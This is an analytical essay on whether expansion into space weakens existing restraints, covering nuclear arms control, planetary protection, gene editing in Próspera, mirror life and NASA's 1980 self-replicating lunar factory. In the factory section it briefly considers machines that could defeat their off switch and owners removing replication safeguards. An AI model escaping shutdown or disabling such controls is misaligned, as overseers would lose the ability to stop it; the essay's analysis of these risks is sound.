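No treaty now caps American or Russian nuclear forces, and no negotiations on a replacement have started. Multilateral agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban remain, but they do not limit how many warheads the two countries can have. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

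The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration promising "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), but gave no timetable. Putin described the declaration's aims as modest and said that no government would be compelled to follow it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals, but the declaration does not mention AI.

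Golden Dome did not cause New START to expire. The treaty had a fixed term, the war in Ukraine had already ended cooperation on inspections, and the United States wanted a deal that included China. Eight months after Trump ordered interceptors in orbit, Russia offered to keep the treaty's limits, which suggests that the plan alone did not make Russia abandon them. But Putin warned in the same statement that deploying such interceptors could nullify Russia's efforts to preserve the limits. The programme therefore matters mainly as an obstacle to the next treaty.

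In 2019 the United States left another treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. That missile flies within the atmosphere, and the dispute had little to do with space. Nuclear arms control was failing where no new frontier was involved, so its general decline is weak evidence for restraint reversal.

### Are ballistic missiles space weapons?

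Deudney can answer that space was involved all along, since he counts ballistic missiles as space weapons. He also counts missile defences as space programmes, because they depend on satellites to detect and track their targets. On this definition, the 2002 withdrawal was a decision about space weapons even though the interceptors were in Alaska. His definition also explains his most ambitious proposal, the "complete dismantlement" of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. In Issues in Science and Technology, Perkovich calls this goal laudable but thinks Deudney neglects the possibility that nuclear deterrence has prevented wars between major powers.

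Globus, who counts only weapons based in space, writes in The Space Review that civilian space development has contributed little to missile programmes. He compares blaming space settlement for nuclear missiles to blaming the car industry for tank warfare. The comparison helps his case less than he intends, because car makers built many of the tanks of the Second World War.

Deudney's wider definition makes this his best case for the danger of space weapons, but it creates a timing problem for restraint reversal. If missiles are space weapons, the frontier opened when the first intercontinental missiles flew in the late 1950s, more than a decade before the ABM Treaty. Governments created the treaty because of weapons that crossed space, and they verified compliance from orbit.

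Under Globus's narrower definition, the frontier is placing interceptors in orbit, and the evidence is more mixed. Plans for them helped to wreck the Reykjavik talks and now complicate the replacement of New START, but the ABM Treaty outlasted the first attempt and ended for another reason. The narrower definition also weakens Globus's claim about civilian spaceflight. Lair and colleagues credit SpaceX and other companies with cutting launch costs enough to remove some of the obstacles to Brilliant Pebbles. At the future price of $500 per kilogram that CBO assumes, launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the orbital interceptors. Launches in the 1980s cost tens of times as much per kilogram, so launch alone could have cost more than all the satellites.

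## Biological limits: planetary protection, gene editing and special zones

Arms treaties mostly restrain governments, but limits on biology also have to restrain scientists, clinics and companies, which can move abroad more easily than a government can leave a treaty. The rules against carrying microbes between worlds exist because of space travel, and NASA is revising them as it prepares to send people to Mars. Other limits, such as national laws on editing embryos and selling untested gene therapies, face pressure mainly from people who want to work under different rules on Earth.

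### How clean a spacecraft must be

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires parties to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds when they explore them, and to protect Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. The treaty does not define that term. The detailed guidance comes from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. COSPAR (2026) describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding, so the policy's force depends on space agencies and governments adopting it.

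Planetary protection policy mainly protects science. A microbe from Earth might multiply on Mars, or turn up in a sample and look like Martian life. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2025), a slide presentation by NASA specialists, notes that the rules do not cover litter and that the office is not "the Mars Protection Agency".

| Category | Missions | Main precautions |
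|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies that reveal little about the origin of life, such as Io | Basic documents |
| II | To the Moon, Venus, Jupiter and comets | Documents, and for lunar landings a list of organic materials |
| III | Orbiting or flying past Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Cleanrooms and a low risk of an accidental crash |
| IV | Landing on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Limits on living microbes aboard |
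| V | Returning to Earth with samples | For Mars, containment of all unsterilised material |

The limits for Mars landers are counts of bacterial spores, dormant cells that withstand heat and drying. An ordinary lander may carry up to 300 spores per square metre on average, 300,000 on all its surfaces and 500,000 in total. A lander that looks for living organisms, or enters a "special region" where Earth microbes might multiply, may carry only 30 on its surfaces, though engineers can instead apply that limit to the parts that touch the sample or the region. They reach the figure partly by calculation. They clean the hardware to the ordinary limit, then treat it, often with heat, by a method known to leave no more than one spore in 10,000 alive, which cuts the maximum from 300,000 to 30.

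### Tardigrades on the Moon

In April 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon. It carried an archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, which had added several thousand dormant tardigrades, animals less than about a millimetre long that can survive years of drying. SpaceIL, which built the lander, did not know about them, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)*. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* quotes the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, as saying that space agencies dislike late changes, "so we just decided to take the risk".

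Beresheet flew on an American rocket, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the payloads of such launches. But according to SpaceWatch.Global, the foundation does not appear to have told the FAA either.

The tardigrades probably died. Traspas and Burchell, in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, found that tardigrades survived impacts at up to 0.9 kilometres per second, which produced a shock pressure of 1.14 gigapascals, but did not survive faster ones. CosmoQuest's *Tardigrades Designed for High Impact Collisions* (2021) explains that they might have survived being slowed by sand, but not the shock of the spacecraft's metal frame hitting the ground.

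The Moon is in Category II, which has no limit on microbes, so the foundation did little scientific harm. Its concealment of the cargo is more worrying, because the Outer Space Treaty relies on governments to supervise private missions, and they cannot supervise cargo they don't know about. This was a small case of the escape route, but the foundation got around the review on Earth, before launch, so distance played no part.

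### NASA's changes for the Moon and Mars

NASA (2020) issued two temporary directives, one on the Moon and one on crewed missions to Mars. The lunar directive moved most of the Moon to Category I but kept the poles and the Apollo landing sites in Category II, according to SpaceNews. This partly reversed an earlier tightening. The Moon had moved up to Category II after scientists discovered ice at its poles, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines*.

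COSPAR followed NASA only in part. In May 2021 it kept the whole Moon in Category II but shortened the list of materials required for most landings to those the propulsion system might release (Space Daily, *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, 2021). That September NASA replaced its lunar directive with *NPR 8715.24*, which set new rules for robotic missions. The American exception had lasted little more than a year and had mostly reduced paperwork.

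The other directive, NASA's *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020), was less of a relaxation than its reputation suggests. In it, NASA accepted that crews would inevitably contaminate Mars, made protecting Earth the highest priority, and ordered studies of how to manage the risk, but did not set a looser limit. NASA extended the directive to September 2025, and Benardini and colleagues listed it as cancelled that December.

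Planetary protection methods have to change before people land on Mars, because nobody can clean an astronaut to the standard of a lander. A human body contains roughly 38 trillion bacteria, although few of them are spores. COSPAR concedes that a crew cannot do everything inside closed systems, but it says that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars", even if the methods differ.

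In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to move away from spore counts. His directive, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), requires each mission to keep the chance of harmful contamination to 1 in 10,000 or less. Engineers would estimate that chance by modelling how microbes might leave the spacecraft, travel and survive. Missions that look for life keep the existing requirements. NASA's planetary protection officer must recommend further changes by December.

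*COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option for Mars the same month. Missions could choose between the spore limits and a modelled probability of 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The panel sent the proposal to COSPAR's Bureau for final approval.

### Erosion or better information?

There is a good scientific case for the change. According to COSPAR's policy, the spore limits grew out of attempts to meet a 1 in 10,000 probability, so the new option returns to the original target without raising it. Isaacman adds that the target reflected what heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s, which makes it rather arbitrary in either form. Researchers also now know much more about Mars. In *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, Cowing (2026) describes a study that found spores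 spreading from a lander were unlikely to contaminate later samples. NASA has also asked a team with expertise in microbiology, the Martian atmosphere and space law to review the Mars rules (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*).

But a modelled probability is harder for outsiders to check than a count of the microbes grown from a swabbed panel. The model's result depends on assumptions about survival and transport that the mission's own engineers may choose.

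A per-mission limit also allows the total risk to grow with the number of missions. If each of n missions independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This chance is about 0.1 per cent for ten missions, which is COSPAR's default ceiling for a whole planet. It rises to about 9.5 per cent for a thousand missions, which a settlement might need.

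NASA's reasons are also mixed. The directive mentions faster exploration and preparation for human missions as well as better science. Benardini and colleagues wrote that the current rules were insufficient for crewed missions and for robotic spacecraft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. Cost is a weaker reason. Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Towards Crewed Missions* (2026) cites a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of landing the agency's Rosalind Franklin rover.

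This is the need route, but so far it has changed how missions demonstrate compliance more than how much contamination they may cause. Crewed missions will be a harder test of the limits. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) says that policies "will have to drastically adapt" to crews, and proposes a way to assess microbes that settlers would deliberately take to Mars to make food or materials. Wordsworth, Cherubim and colleagues (2025), in *Applied Astrobiology*, favour spreading life into space and expect strict sterilisation to give way to "a pragmatic approach", but they also want scientists to search for life before crews arrive. Better data cannot settle all of this, because people also disagree about what other worlds are for, as the title of *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) suggests.

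### Samples from Mars

The rules for bringing material back to Earth are stricter, and nobody has relaxed them. A spacecraft returning from Mars must not break open on landing, and scientists must keep unsterilised samples sealed in a secure laboratory while testing them.

NASA's Perseverance rover has collected samples on Mars, but a spending bill that the House passed in January 2026 removed almost all funding for bringing them to Earth, according to Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home*. Semafor's *NASA won't bring back Mars sample* (2026) reports that returning them would have cost $11 billion and taken until around 2040.

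China may therefore be the first to return samples from Mars. It plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission around 2028, drill up to two metres into the surface and bring samples back around 2031, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tianwen 3 Probe to Seek Proof of Past Life on Mars* (2026). Its engineers have put the mission in the strictest return category, and the Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center's *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (2026) describes a national standard based on COSPAR's policy. A great power is thus preparing to follow a voluntary rule during a race for prestige, which counts against Deudney's argument. However, China also has its own reason to be careful, because contaminated samples could ruin its search for life.

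### Editing people for other worlds

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations can inherit the change. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Most of these limits are national, though the Oviedo Convention of 1997 binds about 30 European states. In the United States, a clause that Congress first added to the budget in 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for such pregnancies.

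The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this norm in 2018, when he announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

Christopher Mason, a geneticist at Cornell University who co-wrote *Applied Astrobiology*, argues in *The Next 500 Years* (2021) that people have a duty to preserve life by spreading it beyond Earth. He favours engineering settlers' genomes, which could help them survive there. One danger they would face is radiation. Measurements by NASA's Curiosity rover imply a dose of about 1 sievert for a Mars mission of about 860 days, which exceeds NASA's career limit of 0.6. In 2016 Japanese researchers gave cultured human cells a tardigrade gene for a protein called Dsup, which reduced X-ray damage to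 the cells' DNA by about 40 per cent.

This is far from a treatment. In 2023 another group found that Dsup increased DNA damage in cultured neurons. An adult astronaut would also need only a non-heritable therapy, which laws on embryos do not forbid. Heritable editing becomes relevant for children born on Mars, but a few metres of soil over a habitat would block most of the radiation there. Mars's gravity, only 38 per cent of Earth's, is harder to fix, but nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go normally under it or which genes would help.

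Ethicists object that a child cannot consent to experimental gene edits that her own children would inherit. Supporters can answer that she cannot consent to being born on Mars either, and that parents who expose her to radiation should at least protect her from it. This answer assumes that having children there is acceptable. A habitat that is safe only for edited children is a reason to improve the habitat or to wait. Editing might also make it harder for them to leave Mars, if bodies suited to Martian gravity coped badly on Earth.

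No space agency is known to have edited anyone's genes for spaceflight. People have tried to avoid limits on embryo research by moving the work to other countries, but not to space. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that combined genetic material from two women. The FDA had not allowed the procedure, and his team had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up that studies embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

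### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. A 2013 law let it write its own civil and commercial rules, but Honduran criminal law still applied. A company there may follow the regulations of an approved foreign country or propose its own, if it carries insurance.

Minicircle, an American start-up, has used this freedom to offer injections of a gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The added DNA is meant to stay separate from the patient's chromosomes, so its effect should fade and the patient's children should not inherit it. The company's first trial had roughly 40 participants and no control group, which makes its claims about muscle and ageing hard to assess. It then charged customers about $25,000 each. The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson was one of them, but there is no reliable public count of the others.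 The FDA has not approved the treatment, but Americans can legally travel to Honduras for it.

Honduras has tried to close the zone for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Many Hondurans saw it as a surrender of sovereignty, and people in a neighbouring village feared losing their land. Congress repealed the law unanimously in April 2022. The company behind Próspera responded with an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion under a trade agreement with the United States. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that such zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera kept operating, arguing that its investors had a 50-year guarantee of legal stability.

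Some of Próspera's supporters want similar places in the United States. In 2023 Donald Trump proposed up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land, and in 2025 a coalition linked to Próspera lobbied for zones where companies could test drugs or build reactors without the usual federal approvals. The cities were still only a proposal at the end of 2025. Montana had already loosened its own rules that May, with a law allowing licensed clinics to sell treatments that had passed only the first stage of human trials.

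Defenders of these zones point out that a new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, some of whom die waiting. They think that competent adults should be free to take risks that insurers will cover, and that competition between jurisdictions would show which regulations are worth keeping. This argument is reasonable for a follistatin injection, because the customer bears nearly all the risk, but it does not extend to a heritable edit or a contagious organism, which could harm people who never consented to the risk.

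Próspera is a clear example of escape from the FDA's rules, but those rules still hold in the United States, and patients were travelling abroad for unapproved treatments long before the zone opened. Montana's law may be more important because it loosened a limit within the United States.

### The Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention covers a member country's laboratories in space, but its lack of inspectors has already made cheating easier on Earth. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

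The Soviet biological weapons programme did not need a frontier, and a modern one would not either. A hidden weapons laboratory would be much cheaper to run in a large city than on the Moon, where supplying it would require rocket launches that others could see. A lunar laboratory might also be easier for outsiders to visit, because the Outer Space Treaty includes a right to visit bases on the Moon and the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent.

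The greater danger to the convention is suspicion. Because the convention permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as vaccines, a rival who could not see inside an isolated laboratory might assume it was making weapons and start a weapons programme of its own. This would be the threat route, but there is no sign of it yet.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody is known to have built a whole cell from them.

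In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless research showed they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium, and most viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had been trying to create mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal. The group did not ask for a ban on mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

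This is relinquishment in Deudney's sense, but no treaty requires it. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon but not out of curiosity. The scientists expected building one to take at least a decade, so abstaining sacrifices little for now, much as giving up balloon bombs did in 1899. Space could later provide a reason to reconsider. Settlers who depended on tanks of bacteria for food might want a strain that viruses could not destroy, and a researcher might argue that an isolated station made the work safe.

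### Would a vacuum make research safer?

Globus recommends isolated stations for risky research in general, but he weakens his case in The Space Review. He concedes that such work would be easier to hide among hundreds or thousands of orbital habitats than on Earth, and that a civilisation in space could create a dangerous new species more easily because the work could be "tucked away" in a few settlements.

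Isolating a test site fails to contain even accidents if someone carries an infection home. The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1971 a scientist on a passing research ship apparently caught smallpox from a test and carried it to the port of Aralsk, where ten people fell ill and three died. The sea later shrank until the island joined the mainland.

Containment has also failed on space missions. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in case they had brought back microbes, but the recovery team had already opened their capsule in the Pacific. The historian Dagomar Degroot found in 2023 that officials knew the quarantine would probably fail to contain a lunar organism. In 2004 the parachute of NASA's Genesis capsule failed to open, and the capsule broke apart in the Utah desert. Its samples of the solar wind were harmless, but a mirror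 bacterium released in such a crash might not be.

A robotic laboratory that sent back only data would avoid most of this risk. It would have to be far enough from Earth that it could not fall out of orbit, and its owners would have to give up examining anything by hand. Other governments would still want to know what the laboratory was making.

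## Self-replicating machines and nanotechnology

No treaty limits nanotechnology, so there is little formal restraint for a new frontier to reverse. There is a voluntary norm against building machines that can copy themselves outside controlled environments. Space development gives people a reason to abandon that norm, because self-copying machines would be especially useful where they could make equipment from local material such as lunar soil instead of having it launched from Earth.

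### Grey goo and Bill Joy's proposal

Most nanotechnology on sale today consists of fine particles and materials that cannot copy themselves. The fear is about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by placing molecules in chosen positions. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A machine that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself, and the two could then build two more. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People later called this grey goo.

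*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry about grey goo to a 1972 lecture by Freeman Dyson, the physicist who had worked on Project Orion. It also quotes a list of five abilities that grey goo would need in one small package: moving about, keeping out harmful chemicals, carrying and reading its own design, digesting whatever it found, and building new parts from the result.

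Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 that self-replicating machines could consume the Earth's living matter in about a week. But in the same paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, he concluded that people watching for them could probably detect them early enough to respond, because machines that copied themselves quickly would give off a lot of heat and slower ones would leave more time.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wider public that April. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Unlike guns and bombs, all three might produce things that multiply. Joy proposed relinquishment "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than a weapons ban because it would also stop research with peaceful uses.

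The philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was unrealistic. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but opposed relinquishment for three reasons: governments have never managed to ban a whole technology that also had valuable civilian uses, researchers need to study dangerous machines and microbes to defend against them, and giving up the technologies would leave people more exposed to natural dangers such as epidemics and asteroids. Hughes preferred international regulation, with inspectors and real penalties.

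Hughes mistakenly writes that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, when it had only rejected the proposed inspection agreement. The convention suggests a narrower kind of relinquishment than Joy's, because its parties gave up biological weapons but continued other work in biology. Engineers could likewise give up free-living replicators and keep the rest of nanotechnology. Hughes's objections are much weaker against that proposal, provided that the replicators are not needed for anything important.

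### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler co-founded, had already begun drafting such a norm at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999. Joy joined a later session and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The version published in 2000 states that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

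The guidelines recommend several ways to make replicators safe:

- A machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped.
- It could receive its building instructions by radio and store none of them. Engineers call this a broadcast architecture.
- It could carry a termination date, after which it stops.
- It could store its design in encrypted form. A copying error would then turn the design into nonsense, so the machine would fail to copy itself instead of producing a slightly different offspring that might evolve.

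In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the norm look easier to keep by arguing in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. Phoenix (2003) had already described, in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a large machine containing many small fabricators, whose products other parts of the machine would join into bigger ones. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised their conclusion that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient.

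Phoenix's design should be able to make a second nanofactory, but only if someone supplied power, purified chemicals and instructions. Its small fabricators could not work outside the factory. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a part removed from such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket. The number of factories could still grow exponentially, but people would control each step.

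Jacobstein's draft, the sixth version of the guidelines, warned that existing arms treaties might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. The drafting group still did not endorse a treaty. Its members feared that a ban would restrain only those who obeyed it, and carbon, the likely raw material, is far easier to obtain than uranium. They preferred professional self-regulation and cited the American genetic engineering guidelines of the 1970s, which private companies followed voluntarily.

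That precedent is encouraging but only loosely comparable. Biologists were already altering genes when they accepted those rules, whereas by late 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a nanofactory, let alone a free-living replicator. The Foresight norm and the scientists' promise not to make mirror life are both still voluntary, and their supporters have given up almost nothing by adopting them.

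### NASA's factory on the Moon

The best-developed plan for a machine that would copy itself from natural materials is for a lunar factory, and it does not involve nanotechnology. One team designed the factory during a ten-week study that NASA sponsored in Santa Clara, California, in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

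The NASA team started from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown in the 1940s and 1950s that self-copying machines are logically possible. His machine uses one instruction tape in two ways. It first follows the tape to build a new machine from spare parts, then copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting it. This answers the sceptics' objection that a self-copying machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann assumed that the spare parts were already available, but the NASA team had to work out how to make them from lunar soil.

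Its "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to chemical plants, which would use acid to extract metals and other materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts into more machinery. A central computer would direct the work, and a roof of solar cells three or four metres up would supply the power.

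Unpacking would take one working year. The factory would then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for a complete copy. The team chose both figures as trial values and called its numbers crude estimates. Its estimates for the seed totalled between 63 and 146 tonnes, so 100 tonnes was at least consistent with the design.

### How fast it would grow

If every factory copies itself once a year, an initial 100 tonnes grows to 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes after n years, which is about 100,000 tonnes after ten years and 105 million tonnes after twenty. The total depends heavily on the copying time. After twenty years, it is about 100,000 tonnes if each copy takes two years, and 1,600 tonnes if each takes five.

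The team's own schedule was slower than one doubling per calendar year. Its growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. The first working year is also spent unpacking. After 20 working years, or 40 calendar years, the table shows 524,288 seed-sized units with an output of 52 million tonnes a year. (A formula in the accompanying text gives only 1,900 tonnes, evidently by mistake.) The team also considered a faster method, in which all existing machines would work together on each new unit. Output would then reach roughly 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 working years, a figure the team compared with the industrial output of all humanity.

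Exponential growth would eventually run out of room. The team calculated that about 3 billion factories would cover the Moon. Twenty doublings would produce about a million factories, occupying only about 0.03 per cent of the surface, but fewer than 12 more doublings would fill it. Growth would probably slow long before then, because factories surrounded by others would have no fresh soil beside them and no room for a copy.

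### Smaller seeds and bigger plans

Later designers have tried to start with less mass. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), the seed weighs 10 tonnes and grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to copy itself. Another plan would land about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over roughly 20 years. People on Earth would operate the robots at first, and the industry would make more of its own parts with each generation. The plan would end with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes if engineers launched 41 tonnes and manufacturing went faster.

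The 1980 team also estimated that self-copying probes, starting from a single spacecraft, could visit the nearest million stars in about 10,000 years, though supervising them would be a separate problem.

In February 2026 Elon Musk used similar language when he wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years. The phrase suggests that SpaceX wants lunar industry to expand using local materials. It does not commit the company to machines that copy themselves, since a city can also grow because people keep sending it equipment.

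### Closure

In engineering, closure is the share of a factory's needs that it can meet itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the same lunar design, distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has full closure if it can make all its parts, power itself and direct its own work, and partial closure if it needs something essential from outside.

Existing machines have only partial closure. Freitas and Zachary mention a Japanese plant, planned for 1980, where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff, but such a plant still needs suppliers. RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, printed the plastic parts for a copy of itself in 2008, but people had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the copy.

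The last few per cent are the hardest. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own machinery. The amount depends mainly on how many chemical elements the machinery contains, because some are very rare on the Moon.

| Composition of the machinery | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
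| Typical non-fuel materials used by Americans | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Full range of materials in US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

For all three, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough to reach 90 per cent. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore report that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. They call these imports "vitamin parts", and suggest computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The Foresight group used almost the same word for a recommended safeguard, which the cheapest early lunar factory would therefore have even if no one required it.

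### Would the factory break the norm?

Strictly, the Foresight guidelines cover molecular nanotechnology, whereas the NASA factory would cast basalt and aluminium. This supports Roy's view that nanotechnology would be useful in space but not essential. Space development needs machines that copy themselves, whatever their size.

The reasoning behind the norm still applies, and so does Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to make another like itself. A factory that imports its chips or receives its instructions from Earth does not meet this definition. A fully closed and automatic lunar factory would, and the Moon is a natural environment that nobody controls.

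So the norm does not conflict with most of what lunar industry would need in its early decades. The conflict begins at full closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly 100 per cent closure as the critical requirement for true self-replication, and that degree of closure would also let a factory keep running after its owners wanted it to stop.

Even then, the danger would differ from grey goo, because a factory 120 metres wide could not spread on the wind and would have no living things to consume on the Moon. The 1980 team thought replicators on Earth might compete with people for space and energy or smother them in waste, but saw no such competition on the Moon. It was more worried about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might become too numerous to stop.

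Other governments would be more immediately concerned about what the factory made. The team's list of products includes rocket fuel and parts for electromagnetic launchers that throw lunar soil into orbit. A country that owned such an industry could build weapons on a scale its rivals could not match, and those rivals might respond by abandoning limits on their own weapons. This would be the threat route, and it could happen even if the factory stayed completely under its owner's control.

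### Would owners keep the safeguards?

Dependence on imported parts is a good safeguard at first. If imports make up 4 per cent of the machinery, the first copy of a 100-tonne factory needs only 4 tonnes of them. But in the twentieth year of annual doubling, the factories would add 52 million tonnes and need about 2.1 million tonnes of imports, or some 21,000 landings of 100 tonnes each. The owner would have to slow the growth or learn to make the parts on the Moon.

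This pressure is weaker for light parts. If chips made up 0.1 per cent of the mass, the same year's growth would require about 52,000 tonnes of chips, or roughly 520 landings. That is still a lot, but chips are also among the hardest things to make. A rule reserving chip-making for Earth would therefore burden the owner much less than one requiring imports of steel or bearings. A settlement that wanted independence might still object, because whoever supplied the chips could stop its growth.

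Control by radio would be fairly easy on the Moon, where a signal from Earth arrives in little more than a second. The 1980 team pointed out that large factories also have the advantage of distributing power from a central source, unlike living things, which produce energy in every cell. A radio command could therefore cut the power to one unit or to all of them.

The team also proposed instructions that would count each generation and stop the copying after a set number. This would protect against accidents, but not against an owner who decided to raise the limit. A manufacturer might instead sell "mule" factories, which could make goods but lacked some software or equipment needed to copy themselves. The team expected a black market in kits that would restore this ability, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long once it was on sale.

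None of these measures is certain to work on a machine clever enough to remove them. The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to defeat its off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its hardware. An automatic factory that repaired itself would have some of these abilities for ordinary commercial reasons.

The financial temptation could be large. In one of the team's examples, a factory grows a thousandfold over 20 years and each unit makes goods worth its original cost every year. With inflation at 10 per cent, two days of production would then repay the investment. The calculation assumes that prices would not fall as supply grew, which is unlikely, but even if returns were a hundred times lower, the owner would still recover the money within a year.

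The owners of a Martian factory would have more reason than the owners of a lunar one to seek full closure. Ships can leave for the Moon at almost any time, but not for Mars, and radio commands take much longer to reach Mars. A factory there that depended on Earth for parts and instructions would often have to wait for them. Other people would also find it harder to see what had been built on Mars than on the Moon.

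## AI limits and computing in orbit

No treaty limits the capabilities of AI systems, so computing in orbit has no international limit to reverse. The main question is whether expansion into space would prevent such a limit or make compliance with one harder to verify. This is less speculative than self-replicating lunar factories, because companies have begun sending AI chips into orbit and plan to send far more.

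### What restrains AI now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, open for signature since 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of the three forbids building more capable systems.

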